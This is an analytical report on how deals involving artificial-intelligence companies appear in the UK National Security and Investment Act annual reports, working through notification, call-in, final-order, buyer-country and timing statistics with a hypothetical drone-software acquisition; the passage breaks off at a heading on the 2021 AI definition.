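# AI deals in the annual reports on the UK's National Security and Investment Act

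## What the annual reports count

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) lets the UK government screen company takeovers and other acquisitions for risks to national security. It came into full effect on 4 January 2022. The government can examine deals in any part of the economy, and the same law applies to British and foreign buyers. It can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, block it or, if the deal has already been completed, order the parties to unwind it. In 17 sectors, officially called "areas of the economy", a buyer needs approval before acquiring a company that carries out certain sensitive activities. These sectors include artificial intelligence, defence, energy and quantum technologies.

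The Business Secretary took the decisions at first, and a minister in the Cabinet Office has taken them since February 2023. The Investment Security Unit (ISU), a team in the minister's department, runs the screening and advises the minister.

The Act also requires the government to report to Parliament every year. It has published five reports so far, and they are the only official public record of most screened deals. The government has no duty to publish anything about an individual acquisition until it makes an order restricting the deal, according to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). Anyone studying how AI deals fare therefore has to work from the reports' totals and know what each total includes.

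### One acquisition from start to finish

In a hypothetical deal, an American company owned by a Canadian group agrees to buy a British firm that writes AI software for military drones. The buyer notifies the ISU on 10 March 2025.

Because the target's work falls within the specified activities, the buyer must send a mandatory notification and wait for approval. If the target's work fell outside those activities, or if the buyer wanted only some of its assets, the buyer could send a voluntary notification instead. Parties do this to obtain certainty, since the minister can examine deals that nobody had to notify. If the buyer completed the deal without approval, the acquisition would be legally void, and repairing it would require a retrospective validation application. The official statistics call all three "notifications". In the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021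 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), the imaginary deal is one of the 954 mandatory notifications, out of 1,143 notifications received in the reporting year 2024-25 (reporting years run from 1 April to 31 March).

Next the ISU accepts or rejects the notification. This is a check on the form, not on whether the deal is dangerous. In 2024-25 the ISU accepted 1,110 notifications and rejected 37, most often because the parties had not used the mandatory form when they should have. This step matters for counting AI deals because it is when notifications are assigned to areas of the economy, based on what the parties wrote. There is no breakdown by area for notifications *received*. The shares by area cover notifications accepted or rejected, so a deal that was rejected and then notified again can appear twice.

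Once the government accepts a notification, it has up to 30 working days to review it. The minister may call in the acquisition for a detailed examination only if he or she reasonably suspects that it may give rise to a national security risk. Otherwise, the government tells the parties that it will take no further action. Either way, the annual report then counts the deal as a notification reviewed. Of the 1,079 notifications reviewed in 2024-25, the government cleared 1,030 and called in 49.

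The government issued 56 call-in notices that year, though, because it also called in seven acquisitions that nobody had notified. The ISU looks for such deals itself, using commercial tools, referrals from other departments and online reporting, according to the UK Government's report for 2023-24, *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024). The call-in rate for notified deals is therefore 49 out of 1,079, or 4.5%. Dividing 56 by 1,079 would overstate the rate, because the 1,079 doesn't include the seven unnotified deals.

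If the government calls in the drone-software deal, the examination can end with a final notification, which closes the case without restrictions, or a final order, which imposes them. The minister can make a final order only after finding, on the balance of probabilities, that the acquisition creates a national security risk, and only if the terms are necessary and proportionate. Most final orders let the deal go ahead on conditions. The reports give separate counts of orders that blocked or unwound a deal and orders that the government later varied or revoked.

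The government issues a final notification when it clears a called-in deal, but also to end the process when the parties withdraw. In 2023-24 it described 33 of 38 decided cases as "cleared", but the parties had withdrawn from 10 of those 33. The other 23 deals went through the whole examination and ended without restrictions. They make up 61% of the decisions, compared with the published 86.8%. The withdrawal figures don't distinguish buyers who gave up because of the screening from those who had lost interest for other reasons.

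### What section 61 requires

Section 61 of the Act sets the minimum content of the reports. They must contain:

- the numbers of mandatory and voluntary notifications accepted and rejected, and the average time each of those decisions took;
- the areas of the economy in which parties gave notifications and in which the government issued call-in notices;
- the numbers of call-in notices and final notifications, and of final orders made, varied and revoked;
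- any financial assistance the government gave in connection with a final order (none in the first four reports).

The government publishes everything else by choice, including the numbers of notifications received and reviewed, the split between notified and non-notified call-ins, withdrawals, blocked deals, and all figures on retrospective validation applications and buyers' countries. The breakdown of final orders by area is also voluntary, so the government could stop publishing how many of its orders concern AI without breaching section 61.

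The Act may not even require the government to publish the number of notifications from each area of the economy. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* report for 2022-23 lists only "the areas of the economy" in which parties gave notifications as statutory information, and puts the number from each area among the extras. The two later reports class the whole breakdown as statutory. If the numbers are voluntary, the government could stop publishing them, as it has done with another voluntary item. The first report included a monthly distribution of accepted notifications by area, which the second left out as too detailed to be useful.

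The format of the data by area has also changed. The first report shows notifications by area only in bar charts, but it gives the number of called-in deals in each area in two small tables. The web version of the 2022-23 report has full tables, with a percentage or count for every area. The 2023-24 and 2024-25 reports use charts, with the underlying numbers in an accompanying spreadsheet that holds all the data published since the Act began. That spreadsheet is the only complete source for areas with few notifications, because the 2024-25 chart of notifications omits any area below 1%. The page for the fifth report, the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2026), also has a spreadsheet as a separate download.

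The annual reports can show that the government called in AI deals, but not what worried it about them. The law firm Dechert makes a fair complaint in *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* that the government does not explain which security concerns lay behind particular call-ins, or why some areas and countries attract more scrutiny than others.

### The totals in all five reports

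The table gives each figure as the government first published it. The earliest column comes from the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2022* (2022).

| | 4 Jan–31 Mar 2022 | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notifications received** | 222 | 866 | 906 | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Mandatory | 196 | 671 | 753 | 954 | 1,135 |
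| Voluntary | 25 | 180 | 120 | 134 | 147 |
| Retrospective validation | 1 | 15 | 33 | 55 | 42 |
| **Notifications reviewed** | not given | 766 | 847 | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| **Call-in notices** | 17 | 65 | 41 | 56 | 60 |
| Notified deals | 17 | 55 | 37 | 49 | 54 |
| Non-notified deals | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| **Final notifications** | 3 | 57 | 33 | 35 | 44 |
| **Final orders** | 0 | 15 | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Deals blocked or unwound | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

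Most of the totals for 2025-26 are in a Cabinet Office press release, *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). The rest are in summaries by three law firms. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) gives the types of notification, Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* gives the split of call-ins, and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives the final notifications.

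The first column covers less than three months and does not belong in a trend. Multiplying it by four would not give a reliable annual figure, because the department expected an unusually busy January, when everyone who needed approval early in the year had to file as soon as the system opened. The column's counts for the later stages of the process are too low, since 14 of the 17 called-in deals were still under examination when the period closed. The absence of final orders therefore means very little.

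Across the four full years, mandatory notifications rose by 69%, while annual call-ins stayed between 41 and 65. The government called in 7.2% of the notified deals it reviewed in 2022-23, and about 4.5% in each year since. In 2024-25 it called in 17% of the deals it reviewed after a voluntary notification (20 of 120), but 3% of those it reviewed after a mandatory one (28 of 912). This may be because parties who don't have to notify mostly do so when they already expect questions. If so, an area with many voluntary notifications could have a high call-in rate without being riskier than others.

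In its November 2020 impact assessment for the bill that became the Act, the government forecast 1,000 to 1,830 notifications and 70 to 95 call-ins a year. Notifications were below that range in the first two full years and have been within it since. Call-ins have been below their forecast range every year. The government also forecast 60 to 85 final notifications a year, which was too high, and around 10 final orders. Final orders have averaged 11.5 over the four full years, close to the forecast, though single years have ranged from 5 to 17.

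The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright says in *NSI Act Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) that the growing number of notifications supports existing concerns that the regime is too broad. Hundreds of extra notifications a year have led to hardly any extra call-ins, which is consistent with that view. It is also consistent with more companies having learned that they must notify, and the totals alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

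### Deals completed without approval

Some companies still don't notify the government of acquisitions when they must. Completing a notifiable acquisition without approval is an offence, and the government identified 60 such offences in 2024-25, up from 34 the year before. It imposed no penalties for them, but required the parties to reassure it that they had taken steps to prevent a repeat. No company or person received a penalty under the Act in any of the first four reporting periods.

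The offence counts are close to the numbers of retrospective validation applications, which were 33 in 2023-24 and 55 in 2024-25. The government probably learned of many of the offences because the parties admitted them and asked for approval, though it does not link the two figures. It also does not break down the offences by area, so we don't know how many involved AI companies. No one can infer from these counts how many deals went unnoticed.

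### Three rules for reading the figures

**One deal can count several times.** The drone-software acquisition would add one to Artificial Intelligence, one to Defence and probably one to Military and Dual-Use. It would also add one to the United States and one to Canada, because the "origin of investment" can reflect the headquarters of both the immediate buyer and its ultimate owner. The percentages for call-ins by area in 2022-23 add up to 205%, so the average called-in deal carried about two labels. In 2023-24, five final orders involved 15 areas of the economy. The area counts therefore can't be added up to get the number of deals, and a final order that appears under Artificial Intelligence may have been made because of a concern about something else the company does.

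**An area's share of call-ins is not its call-in rate.** In 2024-25, 36% of the 56 call-ins, or about 20, involved Defence. The Cabinet Office warns against reading such a figure as the share of defence deals that were called in. Defence accounted for 56% of the 1,147 notifications accepted or rejected, or about 642, which gives a call-in rate of roughly 3%. This rate is approximate because the 20 may include deals that nobody notified and the 642 includes a few rejected notifications.

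**A deal's notification and final decision can fall in different annual reports.** At the usual pace, the ISU would accept the notification of 10 March 2025 later that month, and the minister would call in the deal around the start of May. The notification would then belong to the 2024-25 report, and the call-in and final decision to the next one. The published totals also show notifications carrying over between years. The ISU began 2024-25 with 37 notifications awaiting acceptance, received 1,143 and ended with 33, so it accepted or rejected 1,147, four more than it received. There were also 117 accepted notifications awaiting review at the end of March 2024, and 151 a year later.

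In 2022-23 the government decided 72 called-in cases but issued only 65 call-in notices, because it was also working through cases from the first three months. This mismatch matters most for final orders, where the numbers are small. A year's final orders are best compared with the number of cases decided that year, which gives 17 out of 52 (33%) for 2024-25. Pooling the years also helps. The five reports together contain 239 call-in notices and 218 decisions, of which 46 (21%) were final orders. The difference between notices and decisions implies that around 20 cases were still open on 31 March 2026.

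### Figures that change later

The government corrects old figures in new reports. The 866 notifications of 2022-23 became 865 in the following report, because the original count had included a test notification. The 766 notifications reviewed became 757, which the government attributed to "data quality issues". However, the later report also lists 706 of those 757 notifications as cleared and 55 as called in, which adds up to 761. The call-in rate barely changes (7.2% on the old total, 7.3% on the new one), but these discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the decimals.

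Figures by area have also changed, with less notice. The 2022-23 report lists four final orders and 42% of final notifications for Military and Dual-Use. The 2023-24 report lists five and 44% for the same year, with no footnote on either change. The 2022-23 tables are convenient because they are the only full set in print, but with counts this small, one reclassified deal can make a large difference. Where a printed table and a later spreadsheet disagree, the spreadsheet is the better source because the government publishes its revised figures there.

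## Finding AI's share at each stage

An "AI deal" here is any deal labelled Artificial Intelligence in the official statistics, often alongside several other labels. These deals make up about one in seven notifications. Their share of call-ins has ranged from 7% to 21%, and very few have ended in a final order.

| | Notifications | Call-ins | Final notifications | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
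| **Jan–Mar 2022** | 4th among mandatory; share in a bar chart only | 2 of 17 (12%), joint 6th | Not published by area | 0 of 0 |
| **2022-23** | 16% of mandatory, joint 4th; 8% of voluntary, joint 6th | 7 of 65 (11%), joint 5th | 8 of 57 (14%), 4th | 0 of 15 |
| **2023-24** | Look up (17% at most) | 6 of 41 (15%), 8th or lower | Look up (21% at most) | Look up (0 or 1 of 5) |
| **2024-25** | 15%, 4th | 12 of 56 (21%), joint 5th or lower | 10 of 35 (29%), joint 3rd | 1 to 4 of 17 |
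| **2025-26** | Look up (20% at most) | 4 of 60 (7%), 6th or lower | Look up (25% at most) | 0 of 9 |

"Look up" marks a figure that is missing from the published summaries but should be in the spreadsheet accompanying that year's report. Until someone checks, the leading areas give an upper limit on AI's share. For example, the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) lists Defence (48%), Critical Suppliers to Government (19%) and Military and Dual-Use (17%) as the top three areas for notifications, so AI can't have had more than 17%. The limits for 2025-26 come from the leading areas listed in *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026).

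The 2022-23 row uses the UK Government's tables. The call-in shares for the next three years come from Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). It and the official reports also give shares for other areas, which limit AI's possible rank. For 2023-24, for example, the Cabinet Office names five areas with a larger share of call-ins than AI, and Baker McKenzie's figures add two more, Energy and Data Infrastructure (17% each), so AI ranked eighth at best.

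### AI's disputed rank in 2024-25

Two law firms disagree about AI's rank among sectors by notifications in 2024-25. White & Case's *UK FDI* puts it fourth with 15%, ahead of Advanced Materials and Data Infrastructure with 14% each. Mayer Brown's *The Year In Review* (2025) leaves AI out of its top five and ranks Data Infrastructure fourth and Advanced Materials fifth.

The firms may be counting different sets of notifications. White & Case's percentages cover all notifications, while Mayer Brown labels its ranking as mandatory notifications only. Both can be right if AI had more voluntary notifications and retrospective applications than either Data Infrastructure or Advanced Materials. That is easy to believe for Data Infrastructure, but less so for Advanced Materials, which had 18% of voluntary notifications in 2022-23, compared with 8% for AI.

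The printed official report doesn't settle AI's rank because its text names only the top three areas, but the spreadsheet should. The rank matters little, since rounding means AI's lead over Advanced Materials could be anything from 1 to 22 notifications out of 1,147. Saying that AI had about 15% of notifications is safer than saying it came fourth.

### Turning percentages into deals

The reports round shares to whole percentages, but when the total is small, only one number of deals rounds to the published figure. In 2024-25 there were 56 call-ins, so each made up 1.8% of the total. Eleven AI deals would round to 20%, 12 to 21% and 13 to 23%, so the published 21% must represent 12 deals. The same calculation gives 7 deals in 2022-23, 6 in 2023-24 and 4 in 2025-26.

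This doesn't work for notifications, because the totals are much larger. In 2024-25 the government accepted or rejected 1,147 notifications, and a share rounded to 15% could be anything from 167 to 177 of them. The midpoint, 172, is good enough for most purposes.

The 2022-23 figure takes an extra step, because the government published separate shares for mandatory and voluntary notifications. AI accounted for 16% of the 664 mandatory notifications, or about 106, and 8% of the 171 voluntary ones, or about 14. Together, that is about 120 of 835 notifications, or 14%. This leaves out 14 retrospective validation applications, which the report doesn't break down by area.

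### How often the government calls in AI deals

Dividing call-ins by notifications gives a rough call-in ratio:

- In 2022-23 there were 7 AI call-ins for about 120 AI notifications, or 5.8 per 100. The ratio for all areas was 7.8 (65 for 835).
- In 2024-25 there were 12 AI call-ins for about 172 AI notifications, or 7.0 per 100. The ratio for all areas was 4.9 (56 for 1,147).

AI deals therefore went from being called in less often than average to being called in more often, but the numbers are small. At the average ratio, AI would have had about nine call-ins in 2022-23 instead of seven, and about eight in 2024-25 instead of 12. If each of the 56 call-ins in 2024-25 had a 15% chance of involving AI, matching AI's share of notifications, 12 or more would involve AI about one time in eight. So the 2024-25 figures are weak evidence that the government was more suspicious of AI deals than of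 others.

The ratio is also approximate because the two counts cover partly different deals. Many deals notified in February and March are called in during the next reporting year.

The 2024-25 call-ins also include the seven non-notified deals, and the reports don't show how many of those involved AI. This probably doesn't change the result for that year. Leaving out all non-notified deals would lower the ratio for all areas to 4.3, and AI's ratio would fall below that only if at least five of the seven were AI deals.

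AI's share of notifications is missing for the other two years, so its ratio of call-ins to notifications can't be calculated. In 2023-24 AI had 15% of call-ins. If it also had 14% or 15% of notifications, as in the years on either side, its ratio was about average. In 2025-26 it had 7% of call-ins, so its ratio was below average unless its share of notifications also fell to about 7%. If that share was 15%, AI had about two call-ins per 100 notifications, compared with 4.7 for all areas.

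### Comparison with other areas

The next table applies the same method to four other areas. The ratios are in whole numbers because the rounded shares don't support more precision.

| | Call-ins per 100 notifications, 2022-23 | Call-ins per 100 notifications, 2024-25 | Call-ins 2022-23 | Call-ins 2023-24 | Call-ins 2024-25 | Call-ins 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Intelligence** | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
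| **Defence** | 6 | 3 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 28 |
| **Advanced Materials** | 18 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 15 | Look up |
| **Data Infrastructure** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| **Energy** | 7 | 14 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| **All areas** | 8 | 5 | 65 | 41 | 56 | 60 |

Defence has the most call-ins because it has the most notifications. Its deals are less likely than average to be called in, perhaps because, as White & Case point out, the sector's definition is broad enough to catch even indirect subcontractors to the Ministry of Defence. Advanced Materials deals are more likely than average to be called in. In 2024-25 the sector had slightly fewer notifications than AI but three more call-ins.

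AI is in the middle of this group in both years. Energy call-ins followed a similar but sharper pattern, doubling to 14 in 2024-25 and then dropping to 6. Since an unrelated area moved in much the same way, the cause of AI's rise and fall may not be specific to AI.

### Is the fall from 12 to 4 real?

AI's share of call-ins fell from 21% in 2024-25 to 7% in 2025-26, while Data Infrastructure's rose from 11% to 30%. Baker McKenzie reads such changes as an early sign of the government's evolving priorities, and suggests that the government's interest in data centres may explain the rise in Data Infrastructure. The first step, before looking for explanations, is to check how easily chance could produce these changes.

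One way to test the change is to pool the two years' 116 call-ins, 16 of them AI deals, and divide them at random into groups of 56 and 60. The AI deals would split at least as unevenly as 12 and 4, in either direction, about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). On its own, that would be fairly good evidence of a real change.

But AI is one of 17 areas, and its fall attracts attention partly because it is large. If each area had a 3% chance of a swing this unusual, the chance of at least one such swing would be about 40% (1 − 0.97¹⁷). That is probably too high, since some areas have too few call-ins to swing that far and the areas overlap. Still, 3% is not the relevant figure for a reader who noticed AI because of its fall.

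The choice of starting year matters too, because 2024-25 was AI's highest year. From January 2022 to March 2025, AI deals made up 27 of 179 call-ins, or 15%. At that rate, there would have been nine AI call-ins in 2025-26. There were four, which is low, but by the same test a difference at least this unusual would occur about 12% of the time even if AI's underlying share had not changed. That figure is before adjusting for the 17 areas.

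Both tests also assume that call-ins are independent, which isn't quite true. In 2024-25, two related call-ins led to final orders in a single document, according to the Cabinet Office. Linked deals make large swings more likely.

So the fall could easily be due to chance, and four call-ins are too few to show that the government has lost interest in AI. The planned narrowing of the legal definition of AI cannot have removed deals from the count either, because it had not taken effect.

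The evidence for a real rise in Data Infrastructure is stronger. Its call-ins rose to 18, from 6, 7 and 6 in the three previous full years. Compared with the whole earlier record (23 of 179), chance would produce a difference this unusual about 0.5% of the time, or up to 8% after allowing for comparisons across 17 areas. Some deals involving AI companies may now appear under Data Infrastructure instead, but the published totals can't confirm this because they don't show which labels occur together.

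### How called-in AI deals end

Most called-in AI deals end without restrictions. The government called in nine AI deals between January 2022 and March 2023. The first report, from the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy, lists two of them, and the second lists seven. The government issued eight final notifications for AI deals in 2022-23 and no final orders. The remaining deal either had been cleared before April 2022 or was still open a year later.

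Some of the eight may have been withdrawals, since parties withdrew from 11 called-in deals that year and the report doesn't break these down by area. In 2024-25, AI accounted for 10 of the 35 final notifications. The Cabinet Office named four areas with two or more withdrawals, and AI wasn't one of them, so at least nine of the 10 were probably clearances.

For some years, the number of final orders involving AI has to be inferred. The Cabinet Office says it issued orders in 15 of the 17 areas in 2024-25, all except Synthetic Biology and Transport, so at least one of that year's 17 final orders must have involved AI. The areas with the most orders were Defence (nine), Military and Dual-Use (six) and Energy (five). The report usually lists areas that tie, so AI probably had four at most.

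In 2024-25, the government issued 10 final notifications and between one and four final orders in AI cases. Of these 11 to 14 cases, between 9% and 29% ended in an order, compared with 33% across all areas. Once the government had called in an AI deal, it was no more likely than usual to restrict it, and possibly much less likely.

In 2023-24, AI had at most one final order, because only Defence, Military and Dual-Use, and Communications had more than one. For 2025-26, Baker McKenzie and Clifford Chance list the same eight areas as having final orders, and AI isn't one of them. Advanced Materials had five of the nine orders and Data Infrastructure had three.

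Across all years, AI accounts for between one and five of the 46 orders, or 11% at most. AI's share of all call-ins since January 2022 is 13% (31 of 239). The zero for 2022-23 comes from the original table and is worth checking against the spreadsheet, because the government later revised at least one other area's count for that year.

The annual reports count orders by area but don't link the areas to named deals, so they don't identify the AI order or orders of 2024-25. Readers can look for them in the public notices on the government's website, which summarise each order. There should be 16 notices for the 17 orders, because one notice covers two of them.

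Mayer Brown say that year's conditional clearances and other remedies covered fields such as semiconductor technology, telecommunications, cybersecurity and advanced manufacturing, and don't mention AI. The AI label may therefore belong to a company whose main business was in another field. Macfarlanes' *More screenings, but fewer interventions* lists the usual conditions of an order: keeping capabilities or assets in the UK, restricting the sharing of information, changing how the company is governed, and seeking approval for later sales or changes of ownership.

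## Reading the figures on buyers and processing times

The annual reports break deals down by the buyer's country and give average processing times, but only for all areas of the economy together. They therefore don't show where the buyers of British AI companies come from, or how long the government takes to process AI deals. In 2025-26, for example, the government called in four AI deals and 18 deals linked to China, but the report doesn't show how many, if any, of the AI deals were among those 18.

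The spreadsheets probably don't break down buyers' countries or processing times by area of the economy. The Cabinet Office lists every statistic and chart in its 2024-25 report, and none gives that breakdown. It describes the accompanying spreadsheet as a collection of data already published. The 2025-26 spreadsheet is still worth a quick check.

A freedom of information request produced slightly more detail. *Government intervenes on foreign takeover bids for UK defence* (Norman, 2026) reports that the ISU called in 24 foreign bids from early 2025 to the end of March 2026. Ten targeted the defence sector, nine of them from private equity firms or investment banks and one from a sovereign wealth fund or state-owned vehicle.

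The 24 can't be all the foreign bids called in, because in 2025-26 alone, 29 of the 60 called-in deals had no UK-linked buyer. The request may have covered only financial and state-backed buyers. The answer shows that the Cabinet Office can match a target's sector to the type of buyer, so someone could ask it to do the same for AI. The Cabinet Office might refuse to release very small counts that could identify a deal.

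### Buyers' countries

| | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted notifications** | 806 | 876 | 1,110 | 1,242 |
| UK | 58% | 61% | 65% | 72% |
| US | 26% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
| China | 4% | Look up (4% at most) | Under 2% | 2% |
| **Call-ins** | 65 | 41 | 56 | 60 |
| UK | 32% (21) | 39% (16) | 48% (27) | 52% (31) |
| US | 20% (13) | 22% (9) | 20% (11) | 23% (14) |
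| China | 42% (27) | 41% (17) | 32% (18) | 30% (18) |
| **Final orders** | 15 | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| UK | 4 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| US | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| China | 8 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The call-in numbers in brackets are calculated from the published percentages. China's share of notifications in 2024-25 comes from Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). For 2025-26, Mitchell and colleagues give the shares of notifications, Travers Smith gives the number accepted, and Charles Russell Speechlys' *The National Security and Investment Act, Five Years On* gives the US share of call-ins.

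China's share of call-ins has fallen every year, but the number of China-linked call-ins has hardly changed since 2023-24. The share fell because the government called in more deals from elsewhere.

The UK's share of call-ins has risen every year, which the law firm Mills & Reeve takes as a sign that the government is focusing less on the buyer's nationality. But UK-linked buyers also account for a growing share of notifications. There were 4.5 UK-linked call-ins per 100 UK-linked notifications in 2022-23, and 3.0, 3.7 and 3.5 in the three years since, so the government doesn't seem to have grown more suspicious of UK buyers.

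US-linked buyers have a smaller share of call-ins than of notifications in every year, so on these figures their risk of a call-in is below average. Charles Russell Speechlys, however, describe that risk as proportionate or slightly elevated.

### How a buyer can be both British and Chinese

The immediate buyer and its ultimate owner can each add a country to a deal, so a Chinese group that buys a British firm through a London subsidiary can appear under both China and the UK. A joint bid by a British fund and a Canadian fund would also appear under two countries.

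The withdrawals of 2023-24 show how much the labels can overlap. According to the UK Government, parties withdrew from 10 called-in deals that year. Eight had links to China and seven to the UK, so at least five had links to both. A "UK" call-in may well involve a foreign owner, and the published figures don't show how many UK-linked buyers were wholly British.

### Why 27 out of 32 is not a call-in rate

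In 2022-23, about 4% of the 806 accepted notifications (roughly 32 deals) and 42% of the 65 call-ins (27 deals) had links to China. The two counts cover different sets of deals, so dividing 27 by 32 to get 84% does not give the share of China-linked deals that the government called in.

Ten of the 65 call-ins concerned deals that nobody had notified. These could be among the 27 but not the 32, and the report doesn't give their countries. The government also called in some deals in April and May 2022 whose notifications it had accepted before the reporting year began, and some deals accepted in March 2023 were still awaiting a decision when the year ended. The 4% is rounded, so 4% of 806 could be anything from 29 to 36.

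The call-in rate for China-linked deals was probably at least 28%, or about four times the 7.2% rate for all notified deals. Even if all ten non-notified call-ins and all seven notified deals called in during April and May 2022 had links to China, and the government had accepted those seven before the year began, 10 China-linked deals would still have been accepted and called in during the year, out of 36 at most. This assumes that the ISU linked each deal to the same countries at both stages.

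### Does the government target China?

In the UK Government's 2022-23 report, the Deputy Prime Minister, who then made the decisions under the Act, called it "country agnostic" and promised to judge each case on its merits.

Law firms read the figures differently. Clifford Chance see the regime as country-neutral because UK-linked buyers accounted for the most notifications, call-ins and final orders in 2025-26. Charles Russell Speechlys call the scrutiny of Chinese deals "wildly disproportionate" to their number. White & Case make the narrower claim that the duty to notify is the same for everyone, and describe China as "something of an outlier".

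White & Case's version fits the evidence best. The UK's lead in call-ins is weak evidence about neutrality, because UK-linked buyers send most of the notifications and some of them have foreign owners. The China figures show that a Chinese link makes a call-in much more likely, but not why. Chinese buyers may be more likely to bid for sensitive technology, or the government may regard a Chinese owner as a risk in itself. Telling these apart would require comparing Chinese and other buyers of similar companies, which can't be done from the reports.

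Once called in, cases with links to China ended in final orders about as often as other cases. Of the called-in cases it decided over the four full years, the government made final orders in 18 of the 79 with links to China (23%) and 28 of the 136 others (21%). Withdrawals can be left out only for the last three years, when the rates without them were 26% for cases with links to China and 25% for the rest.

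Called-in Chinese deals ended in an order at nearly the same rate as others, which is some evidence that the government wasn't calling them in on weaker grounds. If it had been, a smaller share of them should have ended in an order. The evidence is limited because the government makes both decisions, so a bias could affect both. An order can also mean anything from light conditions to a block, and the reports don't break down blocked deals by country.

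The 2022-23 report notes that China-linked buyers received the most final notifications, which it calls clearances. That term can mislead because the count includes withdrawals. In 2023-24, withdrawals made up half of the 16 final notifications for China-linked deals.

### The time limits

The 30-working-day review starts when the ISU accepts a notification. After a call-in the government has another 30 working days, which it can extend by 45. Any further extension needs the buyer's agreement.

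These limits are counted in *statutory working days*. After a call-in, the count pauses whenever the government formally requires someone to provide information or attend a meeting, until they have responded. *Calendar working days* include the paused days. Both counts exclude weekends and bank holidays in any part of the UK.

The next table gives medians in working days. The figures for 2025-26 come from Mitchell and colleagues, Travers Smith and Clifford Chance, and the earlier ones come from the official reports.

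| | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filing to acceptance** | | | | |
| Mandatory | 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Voluntary | 4 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| **Acceptance to call-in** | | | | |
| Mandatory | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Voluntary | 27 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| **Call-in to final notification** | | | | |
| Statutory | 25 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Calendar | Not given | 48 | 40 | 47 |
| **Call-in to final order** | | | | |
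| Statutory | 81 | 34 | 70 | 69 |
| Calendar | Not given | 53 | 100 | 97 |
| **Filing to final order** | | | | |
| Statutory | Not given | 86 | 103 | 99 |
| Calendar | Not given | 105 | 136 | 122 |

A call-in usually comes at the very end of the review period, so a buyer who has heard nothing after five weeks can't assume the deal is safe. The reports up to 2024-25 give no average time for the most common outcome, clearance without a call-in. They record only that the government met the 30-day limit every time.

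### The wait before the clock starts

None of the limits covers the time between filing and acceptance, so the government can meet every deadline while the whole process gets slower. This happened in 2025-26, when the median wait for acceptance of a mandatory notification rose from 7 to 11 working days. A buyer who needs approval can't complete the deal during that wait either, so an extra day of waiting delays the deal as much as an extra day of review would.

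The government blames the increase, which it calls "small", on the growing number of notifications, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?*. Mills & Reeve suggest that the ISU may also be spending more time checking that notifications are complete. The day after publishing the report, the government removed from its guidance a long-standing target of accepting notifications within five working days. The median for mandatory notifications had been above that target for three years.

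Some parties wait much longer. Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Investment in UK* (2026) records that a member of the House of Lords asked in April 2026 for the longest and average acceptance times. The government referred the member to the annual report, but the reports give only medians and means, so the longest wait remains unknown.

A rejection delays a deal even longer. In 2024-25 the median time to reject a mandatory notification was 20 working days, up from 13, and a buyer who still wanted the deal then had to file again. The Cabinet Office attributes the increase to one unusually slow mandatory case and one slow voluntary one. This explanation is doubtful, because a single slow case would normally have little effect on the median of 18 rejections.

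### Final-order times rest on few cases

The median time from call-in to final order fell from 81 statutory working days to 34, then rose to 70. The 34-day median comes from only five orders, one of them for a deal that nobody had notified. Leaving out that deal raises the median to 56. The government warns against inferring trends from so few cases.

A&O Shearman see an apparent slowdown since 2023-24, though they also mention this warning. The slowdown depends on starting from that year, because orders have become slightly faster since 2022-23 in statutory working days. One likely reason is that fewer cases now run past the 75 days the government can take without the buyer's agreement. Eight of the 15 orders in 2022-23 came during an agreed extension, compared with one of 17 in 2024-25.

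The median of 122 working days from filing to final order in 2025-26 covers only notified deals. It is based on five cases by Clifford Chance's count, or six by A&O Shearman's. No final orders in 2022-23 or 2025-26 involved AI, so the final-order times for those two years include no AI deals.

### One deal from filing to decision

The timeline below is for the imaginary drone-software deal, which the buyer notified on Monday 10 March 2025. It uses the 2024-25 medians up to the call-in and the 2025-26 medians after it. The last two rows are alternative endings.

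| | Date | Working days since filing | Statutory working days used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer files** | 10 March 2025 | 0 | Clock not started |
| **ISU accepts** | 20 March | 7 | Review begins |
| **Minister calls in the deal** | 2 May | 36 | 29 of 30 |
| **Ending A: final notification** | 10 July | 83 | 24 of 30 |
| **Ending B: final order** | 23 September | 133 | 69 of 75 |

If the minister clears the deal, the parties wait four months. The examination takes 47 working days, but 23 of them don't count towards the limit because the clock is paused. If the minister makes a final order, the parties wait about six and a half months. The examination then takes 97 working days, of which 28 don't count.

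This illustration is not a forecast, because adding the medians of separate stages doesn't give the median for the whole process. Still, the total of 133 working days lies between the published medians of 136 for 2024-25 and 122 for 2025-26. Using the 2025-26 median for acceptance would move every later date back by four working days.

Some summaries make the process look shorter than it is by leaving out the word "working". The Cabinet Office's summary for 2024-25 gives 100 "calendar days" from call-in to final order, but its tables count calendar working days. Travers Smith do the same with the 97-day figure for 2025-26. Counting 97 ordinary days from 2 May would put the final order on 7 August, almost seven weeks too early.

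## Allowing for the legal definition of AI

The AI figures don't cover every deal that involves AI. Most come from buyers who had to notify the government because the target's work met a legal definition, and who named Artificial Intelligence on the form. All five reports use the 2021 definition, which the government plans to replace, so a later report could show fewer AI notifications even if buyers acquire just as many AI companies.

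### What the 2021 regulations cover

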